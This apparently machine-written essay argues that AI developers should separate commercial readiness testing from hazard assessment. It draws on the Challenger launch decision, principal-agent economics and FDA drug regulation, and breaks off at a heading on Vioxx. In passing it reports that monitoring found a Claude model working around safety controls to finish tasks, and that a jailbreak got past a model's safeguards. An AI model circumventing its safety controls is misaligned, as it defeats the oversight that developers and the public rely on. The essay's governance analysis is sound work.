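# Separating commercial readiness testing from hazard assessment at AI developers

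## The two questions a launch review answers

A launch review is the internal process by which an AI developer decides whether, when and in what form to release a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released three versions of its most capable model between June and November 2026, which gives an idea of how often developers now make these decisions. Each time, reviewers must answer two questions. The first is whether the product works well enough to sell. The second is whether the model could help someone build a weapon or cripple a hospital's computers, or do comparable damage on its own, and if so, whether that risk is acceptable.

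The two answers differ in almost every way, but they are easy to treat as one because both inform the same decision about whether to launch. The case for splitting the review depends on how much their differences matter.

### From candidate model to decision

A review starts with the developer choosing which snapshots of a model to test. Snapshots are copies saved at different points in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released with the models in September, mostly covers the final snapshots. Anthropic also tested a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which gives some idea of what the model could do for someone who got around them.

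Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, in areas ranging from biological weapons to coding skill. Outside testers received versions of the model with and without training to refuse harmful requests, and their input informed the company's risk findings and its "launch decision-making". Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff were already using the model. This is called internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. It also produces evidence for the review, since monitoring found the model working around safety controls to finish a task, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered.

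Next the developer chooses safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen conversations and block certain requests), and tests whether they hold. It sets a price and decides who gets access. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model, withhold it, or release it with restrictions. All three outcomes occurred in 2026. *Anthropic releases 'safe' version of its Mythos AI technology* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in April it could not share its new Mythos model with the public because hackers could misuse it, then released a version with guardrails in June. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI held back a model that its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

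### Readiness testing and hazard assessment

Readiness testing checks whether a product works well enough to sell, including its usefulness, reliability, speed, cost and appeal to users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the announcement of the November release, reports many such results. The new models produce output up to 30% faster than the previous pair, testers found that they communicate more clearly, and they cost $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that companies count to measure use) and $40 per million output tokens.

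Hazard assessment is the judgement of how much severe harm a model could cause, through misuse, theft or its own actions, and whether that risk is acceptable. Test scores inform this judgement but do not settle it. In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held this view "with some uncertainty" and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

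Developers usually set out their rules for judging a model's hazards in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for, what safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

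Most frameworks work in two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developer first checks whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. If it has, the developer assesses residual risk, the risk that remains after counting the safeguards. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent is over the threshold even if it refuses to do so. Its residual risk depends on how reliably it refuses and how hard it is to steal.

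Some developers also weigh marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. If several rivals already sell models with the same hacking skill, one more may add little risk. The Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which each developer adds an increment too small to cross any threshold, but the increments compound. The Forum surveyed its members and found that they handled marginal risk differently. Anthropic compared a model's risk before safeguards with a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including rivals' models, did not.

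### One model, two products

Readiness testing covers a product as customers will get it, while hazard assessment has to start from the underlying model. The November release shows why one verdict cannot cover both. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for it.

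The first question is whether the product is ready for customers. The September pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also shared one set of weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Yet Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic disclosed the gap in a footnote, and the software blogger paddo (2026) drew attention to it in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. A customer choosing Fable needs the Fable score, because the Mythos score describes a product most customers cannot buy.

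Hazard assessment needs to test the model without Fable's classifiers, because a thief who copied the weights would have the model without them. Anthropic therefore tests Mythos to measure the model's underlying capabilities and Fable to learn what general users will experience.

Hazard assessment has to cover the product as well as the model, because residual risk depends partly on configuration. Selling Fable to anyone with a credit card carries a different risk from selling Mythos to vetted laboratories, and each needs its own judgement in addition to the one about the weights. Configurations also change after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping harmless requests. This improved the product for biology students, but it also changed the safeguards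 on which any earlier estimate of residual risk depended, and there was no new model to prompt another review.

### Who loses, and what counts as proof

A slow or unreliable product hurts the customer who paid for it and the company, which may lose that customer. The Frontier Model Forum says the frameworks are concerned with serious harm to many people, or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. Hardly any of the victims of such harm would have signed a contract with the developer or had a say in the launch.

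The two questions also concern different parts of a model's range of behaviour. In June Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is a good measure of readiness because honest users can see from it how often to expect an interruption, but it doesn't measure what a determined attacker can do. Within about three weeks of the launch, a single jailbreak (a technique for getting a model past its safeguards) had prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

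A product that works 99 times in 100 will please most buyers, but a safeguard that stops 99 attacks in 100 can still fail against a persistent attacker. With a 1% chance per attempt and 100 independent attempts, the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and a company can ban an account after the third try. But it shows why hazard assessors want to see the model at its most capable, while readiness testers want to see it as customers will. METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in testing.

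The two questions also differ in who bears the burden of proof. A team that wants to launch a product has to show that it works. For hazard, the burden depends on whether the model is above a capability threshold. If it is, the developer must show that the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's framework, for example, bars release of a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Below the threshold, the model can ship unless someone shows that it belongs above. How a developer treats unclear evidence therefore matters a great deal. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy to be informative and used simulated people as targets. Those criticisms of the test are fair, but the uncertainty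 did not delay the launch.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these documents at length, makes a related complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He calls the threshold judgements "a function of vibes" and asks what result would have triggered the next biology threshold. He adds that the judgements are mostly good. Even so, a vague standard of proof makes sensible decisions hard for an outsider to check.

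### Mistakes and timing

A developer can patch a disappointing product, cut its price or withdraw it. It can also cut off access to a dangerous model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall stolen weights or undo an attack. In hazard assessment, too much caution is therefore easier to correct than too little. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public in April and released a guarded version in June, so if that was excessive caution, it delayed public release by about two months. Delay does harm, including to defenders who could have used the model to find flaws in their own systems, but a later release can usually stop that harm from growing.

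The questions also arise at different times. Readiness matters once there is a prospective customer, while a hazard can exist as soon as training has given the model a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company's framework requires safeguards during development at the "Critical" capability level, whatever the release plans. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its Astra model reached that level in September. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a review before internal deployment.

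That report also covers a system called Model 2. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic intends it for internal use only. A company that assessed hazards only in its launch reviews would never assess a model like this one, because it will have no launch.

### Everyday safety, in between

A chatbot that invents a court case, insults a user or handles a conversation about suicide badly has a safety problem in the ordinary sense. By the differences above, such faults belong mostly with readiness, because they show up in typical use, they depend on the configuration, and the developer can often correct them. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models, and that the standing instructions it adds on its own website improved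 the results. But everyday safety does not fit wholly under either readiness testing or hazard assessment, because the person harmed may be a child or someone in crisis, and a death is as irreversible as any harm in a frontier safety framework.

The line between the two questions also blurs for practical reasons. The same classifier can matter to both, because blocking a biology question may stop a poisoner or annoy a student. Anthropic's system card puts tests of political bias and disordered eating between the chapters on weapons and those on coding. Some frameworks also mix the subjects. METR notes that Cohere's covers discriminatory outputs and insecure code, and that NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination alongside chemical and nuclear weapons.

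Reviewers make a mistake when they treat good results on one kind of safety as evidence about the other. A model could refuse every request for slurs and still find an exploitable flaw in a water company's software. The Frontier Model Forum treats the frameworks as an extra layer for the most severe risks, on top of developers' broader policies, which seems right.

### What "too dangerous to exist" can mean

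A model kept off the market still exists. Someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to exist might be asking for any of several further steps, each of which blocks a different route to harm.

The developer can stop training a model, which prevents it from gaining further abilities. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed, eight set conditions for halting development and nine set conditions for halting deployment.

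The developer can also forbid its own staff to use the model. That keeps the model away from the company's code and from the training of later models, but the weights remain on a server where a thief might reach them. Only deleting every copy removes that risk. Deletion wastes the money spent on training and deprives safety researchers of a model they would want to study, and a company that knows how to train the model can do so again. Eleven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey commit the company to protecting weights, but none of the survey's nine common elements is a commitment to delete them.

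### Three strengths of separation

"Separating" hazard assessment from commercial work can mean more or less, depending on what the developer hands over.

When the evidence is separate, different people run the tests. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before release, using remote access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit, and METR signed off on the final text. The evidence came from outside Anthropic, but the two organisations shared control over the wording of the conclusion.

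When the hazard finding is separate from the launch decision, different people state the conclusion. Days before the November release, METR published its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Anthropic then decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, a decision Mowshowitz thinks was wrong. METR could publish its estimate, but only Anthropic could say what followed from it. OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders work inside the company, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups.

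When the decision is separate, different people hold stop authority, which is the power to block a step rather than just advise against it. The US export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are an example from outside the company, although the government used its power after the launch. A developer could also give stop authority to an internal body that has no part in sales. Stop authority does not guarantee the other kinds of separation, since an official who can block a release may still depend on the developer's tests for everything known about the model.

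## How one combined decision distorts the answer

Suppose one committee at an AI developer hears the results of readiness testing and hazard assessment together, then votes once on whether to launch. Even if every member is honest, capable and cares about safety, the vote can go wrong in at least five ways, which need different remedies. The worked examples below use invented figures to show how each problem works, not how large it is at any real company.

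### A good product makes up for a bad safety result

Suppose a committee scores each model out of 100 for quality and for safety. It gives quality a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and it launches any model with a weighted average of at least 70. A model that scores 95 for quality and 20 for safety averages 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 20 = 72.5, so it passes. A separate rule requiring a safety score of at least 60 would stop it.

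Giving safety more weight does not let a single average enforce minimum standards for both safety and quality. Under the original weights, a perfect product earns 70 points from quality alone, which is enough to pass with a safety score of zero. To ensure that no model scoring below 60 for safety passes, the committee would have to raise the safety weight to 0.75. But then a perfectly safe model that did nothing useful would also pass, with an average of 75.

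Even if a real committee never calculates a score, its members can make the same trade-off in conversation when someone presents the sales forecast alongside a worrying test result and asks how everyone feels overall.

Trading safety against quality can be reasonable, because whether a residual risk is acceptable depends partly on what the model is good for. A minimum safety score ignores that. It also treats scores of 59 and 61 differently when the test may be too imprecise to tell them apart. The bigger problem with this committee's average is that the quality score measures the product's value to the company and its customers, while the safety score mostly reflects harm to other people.

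### The company can lose only so much

Suppose a company would gain $2 billion from launching a model, and society as a whole would gain $3 billion, including the company's profit. There is a 1% chance that the model will cause $500 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is therefore $5 billion, so the launch leaves society $2 billion worse off on average.

The company's calculation is different because it can lose at most the $50 billion it has, even if bankruptcy leaves damages unpaid. Its expected loss is 1% of that, or $0.5 billion, so the launch leaves it $1.5 billion ahead on average.

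On these figures, the launch is worthwhile for the company if the chance of disaster is below 4%, but for society only if it is below 0.6%. Between those thresholds, a well-informed board that considered only the company's interests would launch, and everyone else would have reason to object. Better testing would not settle this conflict, since the company and the public already agree on the odds.

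The example assumes that companies care only about money. Directors and staff would have to live through a disaster like anyone else. Anthropic did keep its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, although concern for its reputation could also explain that decision.

A company can also be too cautious, because it leaves out other people's gains as well as their losses. Suppose the possible harm is $40 billion, the chance is 6%, and the company would have to pay for all of it. Its expected loss of $2.4 billion exceeds its $2 billion gain, so it holds the model back, even though society would have come out $0.6 billion ahead. Losses to others make a company reckless mainly when the possible harm far exceeds what the company is worth, which is the scale of harm that frontier safety frameworks address.

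### A failed test gets another try

Suppose a hazard test wrongly passes a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the launch team can rerun the test after each failure and stop at the first pass, a dangerous model has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of passing within five independent tries.

Rerunning failed tests can bias the result even if nobody cheats. Each rerun may have a sensible reason, such as a badly worded question or a new safeguard that needs testing. The bias arises because developers look for errors in the test when a model fails but not when it passes.

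A stricter test would help, but to keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 10% over five tries, it could wrongly pass a dangerous model only about 2% of the time on each try. The developer could instead require five passes in a row, but a safe model that passes 90% of the time would then get through only 59% of the time. Recording every attempt and showing the committee all of them would be easier, and it matters because one pass in five tries is much weaker evidence of safety than one pass in one.

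The 41% figure holds only if the tries are independent, and reruns of one test on one model usually are not. If a dangerous model fails for the same reason every time, rerunning the test adds no risk. A developer that fixes the model after a failure also has good reason to retest it. But training the model on the questions it failed can raise its score without removing the danger.

### The launch date stays put

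Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and testers have a 5% chance of finding it on any given day. They have a 95% chance of finding it within 60 days, but only a 30% chance within 7. Testing tends to come last, so if training overruns by 53 days and the launch date doesn't move, testing shrinks from 60 days to 7.

The committee may not notice whether testing lasted 60 days or 7, because either way it could hear that testers found no serious flaw. If the members initially put the chance of such a flaw at 20%, they should lower it to about 1% after 60 days without a finding, but only to about 15% after 7 days.

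A constant 5% a day is too simple, because testers usually find the easy flaws early and the first week may reveal more than it does in this example. A company can also hire more testers, although nine teams working for a week match one team working for two months only if they look in different places. Deadlines are also useful, because without one a cautious reviewer can always ask for another month while people who would benefit from the model wait. Drug regulators work to deadlines as well.

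### The objectors have to prove danger

Reviewers rarely have conclusive evidence, so the launch decision depends heavily on what they do by default. Suppose they want to be 95% sure before they accept any claim. If they launch only when someone has shown that the model is safe, they will launch when the chance of danger is 5% or less. If they launch unless someone has shown that it is dangerous, they will launch at any chance below 95%. Given the same evidence of a 30% chance of danger, they would hold the model back under the first rule and launch it under the second.

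A combined review can shift from the stricter rule to the looser one without anyone proposing the change. By the time of the vote, the launch has a date, a budget and waiting customers, so people who only have doubts start to seem like the ones who must justify their position.

Something like this seems to have happened on the evening of January 27, 1986, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers about the next morning's launch of Challenger. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, later questioned many of the people on the call.

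The forecast was for 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The engineers feared that the cold would harden the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, so that they would close too slowly to hold back hot gas. The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and that flight had shown the worst leakage. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F.

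George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed NASA's booster project, disputed the Thiokol engineers' reading of the data.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. According to Boisjoly, a senior executive then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

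Boisjoly told the Commission that a colleague had summed up the meeting best: "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe. He said the usual rule was the opposite. Lund, who had changed his mind, similarly said that the roles had switched without his noticing and that "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work".

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the seals did not fail, so nobody could have proved in advance that they all would. An engineer who wrongly predicted that they would all fail would still have been right to stop the launch.

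This evidence is limited because it comes from a man who lost the argument and a man who had to explain why he gave in. The Commission did write that NASA appeared to be making Rockwell, another contractor, prove that a launch was unsafe, but Rockwell was worried that ice on the launch pad might damage the shuttle, and the ice did not cause the accident. On the O-rings, the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

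Mulloy, for his part, argued that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules, which set no minimum temperature for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing a new rule the night before a launch. If the default was to go on as before, Thiokol had to justify the new rule, but if it was to stay within tested conditions, Mulloy had to justify launching in the cold. The data did not settle the matter, since gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), and Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern. The outcome therefore depended on which default people had in mind, and nobody had agreed on one beforehand.

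Two other problems arose the same night. NASA's managers immediately challenged Thiokol's "no", and Thiokol changed it to a "yes" within the hour. When Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior man at the launch site, kept objecting, the managers told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his worries as advice. Rockwell also felt it did not have enough time to work out what the ice would do.

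### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake and that misconduct had little to do with it. She attributed it to the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation gets used to a warning sign by explaining it away each time it appears. Hond (2025), in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, describes how engineers kept applying fixes to the O-ring seals, the shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. PSNet, a US government website about patient safety, summarises Vaughan's book in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005) and includes another cause from her account, which is that people kept what they knew inside their own parts of the organisation.

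Testimony to the Commission fits this explanation well. NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of seal damage, and Mulloy had waived it for six flights in a row. His project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it as one. Even Boisjoly had been comfortable with launching in normal weather.

Vaughan's account and the one about the burden of proof can both be true. Years of harmless leaks would explain why the data did not alarm the managers, and the reversed burden would explain why "we don't know" was not enough to stop the launch. But the two problems need different remedies. Putting the burden back on the people who want to launch does little good if everyone involved has learned to accept weak proof. The organisation also needs someone who has not spent years getting used to the warnings. An AI developer could drift in the same way if it discounted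 one borderline result for each new model, even if every reason for doing so were sound.

### Work that is hard to measure

All five problems can arise in a single meeting. Economists have studied another that develops more slowly, starting when a manager decides what each person's job includes and what to reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the example of a school that pays teachers for their pupils' test scores. The teachers may teach what is on the test and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which no test measures well.

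In their model an employer wants effort on several tasks but can pay only for measured results. Suppose there are two tasks, and the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2. The best rate of pay for measured results on task 1 is then

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. The bottom half of the formula reduces the reward when the measure is noisy, and the top half reduces it when the tasks compete for effort. Suppose the measure is perfect, B₁ and B₂ are both 10, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.8. The best rate is then 10 − 8 = 2, instead of the 10 it would be if the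 tasks did not compete. An employer may therefore have to pay very little for work it can measure perfectly, in order to protect work it can't measure at all. When the worker can switch effort freely between the tasks and the employer needs both, the best policy is a fixed wage with no bonus.

Readiness testing measures speed, sales and complaints within weeks. The quality of a hazard assessment is much harder to see, because most years would pass without a catastrophe even if the assessor were careless. If one team does both jobs and gets bonuses for successful launches, the theory predicts that its hazard work will suffer.

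Dividing the jobs is one remedy, and ending bonuses for launches is another. In favor of division, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two identical workers and many small tasks does best to give one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, and to offer strong rewards only to the worker with the easily measured tasks.

The economists acknowledge that this result depends on generous assumptions. They assume that the employer can divide the tasks however it likes, that errors in measuring one task are unrelated to errors in measuring another, and that effort on any task makes every other task more burdensome. Real workplaces don't always meet these conditions. In a factory, for example, it may be impossible to make one worker responsible for speed and another for quality.

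The last of these assumptions matters most for AI. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured task encourages the unmeasured one too. With C₁₂/C₂₂ at −0.5 in the example above, the best rate rises from 10 to 15. For example, a team that has spent weeks getting the best possible coding performance out of a model has already learned much of what it needs to test the model's hacking ability. This is a good reason to let one team do both kinds of testing.

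Other research also suggests that the case for giving one person both tasks depends on whether the tasks conflict. Balmaceda (2016), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, finds that when tasks do not conflict and the employer sees only one overall result, one person should do everything if success is valuable enough. *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard* (2011) reports an experiment on tasks that do conflict, where effort on one lowers the chance of success on the other. People who held both tasks put effort into both significantly less often than pairs in which each person held one.

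Hazard assessment can help or hinder product work, depending on how close the launch is. If testers find a flaw two months before launch, the product team has time to fix it, but the same flaw found two days before launch threatens the release. The case for separate teams therefore gets stronger as launch approaches.

### Separate advocates

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives a different argument for dividing the work, which would apply even if both tasks were equally easy to measure. In its model, as restated in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), a decision maker needs reasons for and against a change. Investigators have to make an effort to find these reasons, and the decision maker can reward them only according to the final decision, because effort and evidence are too hard to verify.

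In a launch review, the default might be a restricted release. Strong evidence that the model is useful would move the decision to a wide release, and strong evidence that it is dangerous would move it to no release. If an investigator finds both, they cancel out and the default stands. The default also stands if the investigator finds nothing or never looked. The decision maker therefore cannot tell from the decision whether the investigator did thorough work or none.

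To illustrate how expensive this can get, suppose each search costs an investigator $10,000 worth of effort and has a 40% chance of finding evidence.

With two advocates, each wins only if she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A prize of about $42,000 is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the expected total payment to both advocates is $20,000.

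In the combined case, one investigator does both searches and wins a prize whenever the decision moves away from the default. One search moves it 40% of the time. Two searches move it only 48% of the time, because the findings sometimes cancel. Since the second search adds just eight percentage points, the prize has to be $125,000 to justify it, and the expected payment is $60,000. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing, and no prize would be large enough to justify it.

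The advantage of advocates almost disappears when evidence is rare. If each search has a 5% chance of finding evidence, one investigator costs about $21,000 and two advocates still cost $20,000. Even a small saving from shared knowledge would then make a single investigator cheaper.

The model also assumes that investigators care only about pay and cannot forge or hide evidence. Its restriction on rewards matters less than it might seem, because *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension, finds that partisan investigators remain cheaper than impartial ones even when pay can depend on the information they provide. A more serious worry for AI is that the decision maker has to want the right answer, and even two excellent advocates are of limited use when the chief executive they report to stands to gain from the launch.

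Beniers and colleagues add that if one advocate finds strong evidence early, the other can at most return the decision to the default, which earns her nothing, so she stops looking. The decision maker can reward her for restoring the default, which costs more, or ask the advocates to search one after the other, which takes longer or leaves less time for each side. To keep hazard assessors working once a launch looked likely, a developer would have to credit them for findings that led to tighter safeguards, as well as for launches they stopped.

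A launch team may be worse off with a friendly assessor than with an opponent. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Grillo and Monzón, 2022) shows that scrutiny pushes people to improve their proposals, so an expert who favours a proposal can make its approval less likely. This happens when the people behind the proposal are easy to motivate and the alternative to approving it is not too attractive.

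### Which separation answers which problem

Gathering evidence separately is enough to deal with retesting, as long as the people running the tests record every attempt and the launch team cannot discard any. It may also help with the drift that Vaughan describes, because newcomers have had less time to get used to the warnings. It does not solve the problem of a fixed date, because outside testers with seven days will still miss the flaw 70% of the time.

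A combined decision can let product quality offset hazards and require proof that the model is unsafe, so the hazard assessment needs a separate finding. Someone outside the launch team should state whether the model meets the hazard standard, regardless of how good the product is. The model should fail if nobody has shown that it is safe. The finding also has to reach the person who decides. Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, the senior NASA officials responsible for the Challenger launch, told the Commission that they had never heard about Thiokol's objections. Even a committee that hears the finding can decide that the product is good enough to outweigh it, unless someone has the power to enforce the hazard standard.

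Because outsiders bear some of the losses and launch dates are fixed in advance, hazards require a separate decision from commercial readiness. Whoever has the authority to stop a launch must be able to move its date and must not stand to gain from it. An internal board paid in company shares would not qualify, because its members would weigh the company's gains and losses rather than society's. Formal power is also not enough if the people who hold it have a commercial reason not to use it. NASA's George Hardy had said that he would not launch Challenger over Thiokol's objection, so for half an hour Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its advice. But NASA was Thiokol's customer, and Thiokol reversed its advice.

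## How drug regulation divides the work

A drug company in the United States runs and pays for the tests of its drug, but it needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a federal agency, to try the drug on people and later to sell it. Unlike Thiokol, which changed its advice to suit a customer, an FDA reviewer has no customer to please, at least on paper.

Drug law fully separates the decision about a drug from its maker, but the same FDA officials judge both whether the drug works and whether it is dangerous. They weigh benefit against harm and make a single decision.

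### Before the first human trial

A company developing a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and in animals. It then sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, with the results and a plan for the first trial in people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. An ethics committee, often at the hospital running the trial, must also approve the plan.

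The agency objects by ordering a clinical hold, which delays a planned trial or suspends one that has begun. According to the FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, the grounds for holding a first trial include an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury", unqualified investigators and a misleading description of the drug. The agency can also order a hold solely because the application contains too little information to assess the risk. It can hold later and larger trials for the same reasons, or because their design clearly cannot answer the trial's question.

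During a hold, the company cannot give the drug to anyone new, and patients already in the trial normally have to stop taking it. The head of the FDA division reviewing the drug usually orders the hold. The company must answer every deficiency in writing, the FDA reviews the complete answer within 30 days, and the trial can restart only with the agency's permission. A company can always tell an order from advice, because the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) makes the agency's other comments on a trial "solely advisory".

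The burden of proof is split between the FDA and the company. A trial can go ahead if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, so an overworked agency could let one start because it didn't review the application in time. But missing evidence counts against the company. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern about the O-rings, and under this rule that would have been a reason to delay the launch.

A hold also comes early in a drug's development. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, note that human trials typically last five to ten years and that about 90% of the drugs that enter them are never approved. When the first hold decision is made, the company has no launch date to defend and usually not much of a sales forecast. The decision is mostly but not purely about hazard, because a risk that would be unreasonable for healthy volunteers may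 be reasonable for people dying of cancer.

### While the trial runs

In most large trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. The company running the trial often appoints a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians, who see the results for each group as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

In December 2006 such a committee was watching Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, in about 15,000 patients. It found 82 deaths among those taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial at once and gave up on a drug that had cost it roughly $800 million.

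The committee had no legal power to make Pfizer do this. But a company that ignored such advice would have to explain to the FDA, and perhaps to a jury, why it kept giving patients a drug that experts it had chosen thought was killing them. Advice can work nearly as well as a veto when the adviser sees the evidence first and ignoring the advice would look terrible. Still, the company picks and pays the members, and FDA rules require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent.

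### Inside the factory

The law also requires every drug manufacturer to have an internal quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019). The unit can also review production records to check that any errors were investigated.

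The unit's employees can stop their own employer's product. This is workable because the standard is set before the batch is made. The unit checks whether the tablets contain the right dose and are free of contamination, and a hospital's urgent order doesn't affect the result. The company also has a reason to accept a rejection, because selling drugs made in breach of the manufacturing rules is a federal offence and the FDA sends inspectors.

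An AI developer could copy this unit's legal status more easily than its working method. Chemists agree on how to measure the dose in a tablet, but nobody has a comparable specification for how much help with a weapon is too much. An internal AI assessor with the same formal power would therefore have to win far more arguments.

### The approval decision

If the trials go well, the company applies to sell the drug. Cohen and colleagues report that an application can exceed 100,000 pages. FDA doctors, statisticians, toxicologists and chemists each review their own part, and the statisticians often reanalyse the company's raw data. A senior official then signs one decision for the agency.

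The company must show that the drug is safe and provide "substantial evidence" that it works. Since every effective drug harms somebody, the FDA treats a drug as safe when its benefits outweigh its risks for its labeled use. When it approves a drug, the agency usually also decides the dose, which patients should avoid the drug, and what warnings it needs. Cohen and colleagues point out that a rushed review can lead to mistakes in any of these decisions even when the drug should be approved.

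The FDA can convene an advisory committee of outside experts for difficult cases. The committee usually meets in public and votes, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

Regulators keep assessing a drug after approval because trials are too small to find rare harms. Suppose a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, and a drug's trials include 3,000 people. There is a 74% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) that none of them will have it. If 20 million people then take the drug, about 2,000 will have the side effect. The FDA therefore collects reports of side effects from companies, doctors and patients, although many cases go unreported and popular drugs attract more reports because more people take them.

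### Why one judge weighs both

Whether a drug's toxicity is acceptable depends on what the drug is for. Suppose a cancer drug kills 2 in every 100 patients but saves the lives of 20. An official who looked only at harm would have to ban it or set a limit that would also allow a headache pill that killed 2 people in 100.

The earlier objection to trading safety against quality, that the gains and harms go to different people, mostly doesn't apply in medicine. The same patient might be harmed or cured by a drug, and can refuse it after talking to a doctor. The official who weighs the drug's risks against its benefits also gets no share of the profit.

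So a joint decision is right for most medicines, but it can still go wrong. The FDA's record shows several ways an independent judge can lose some of its independence.

### Vioxx and the office that approved it

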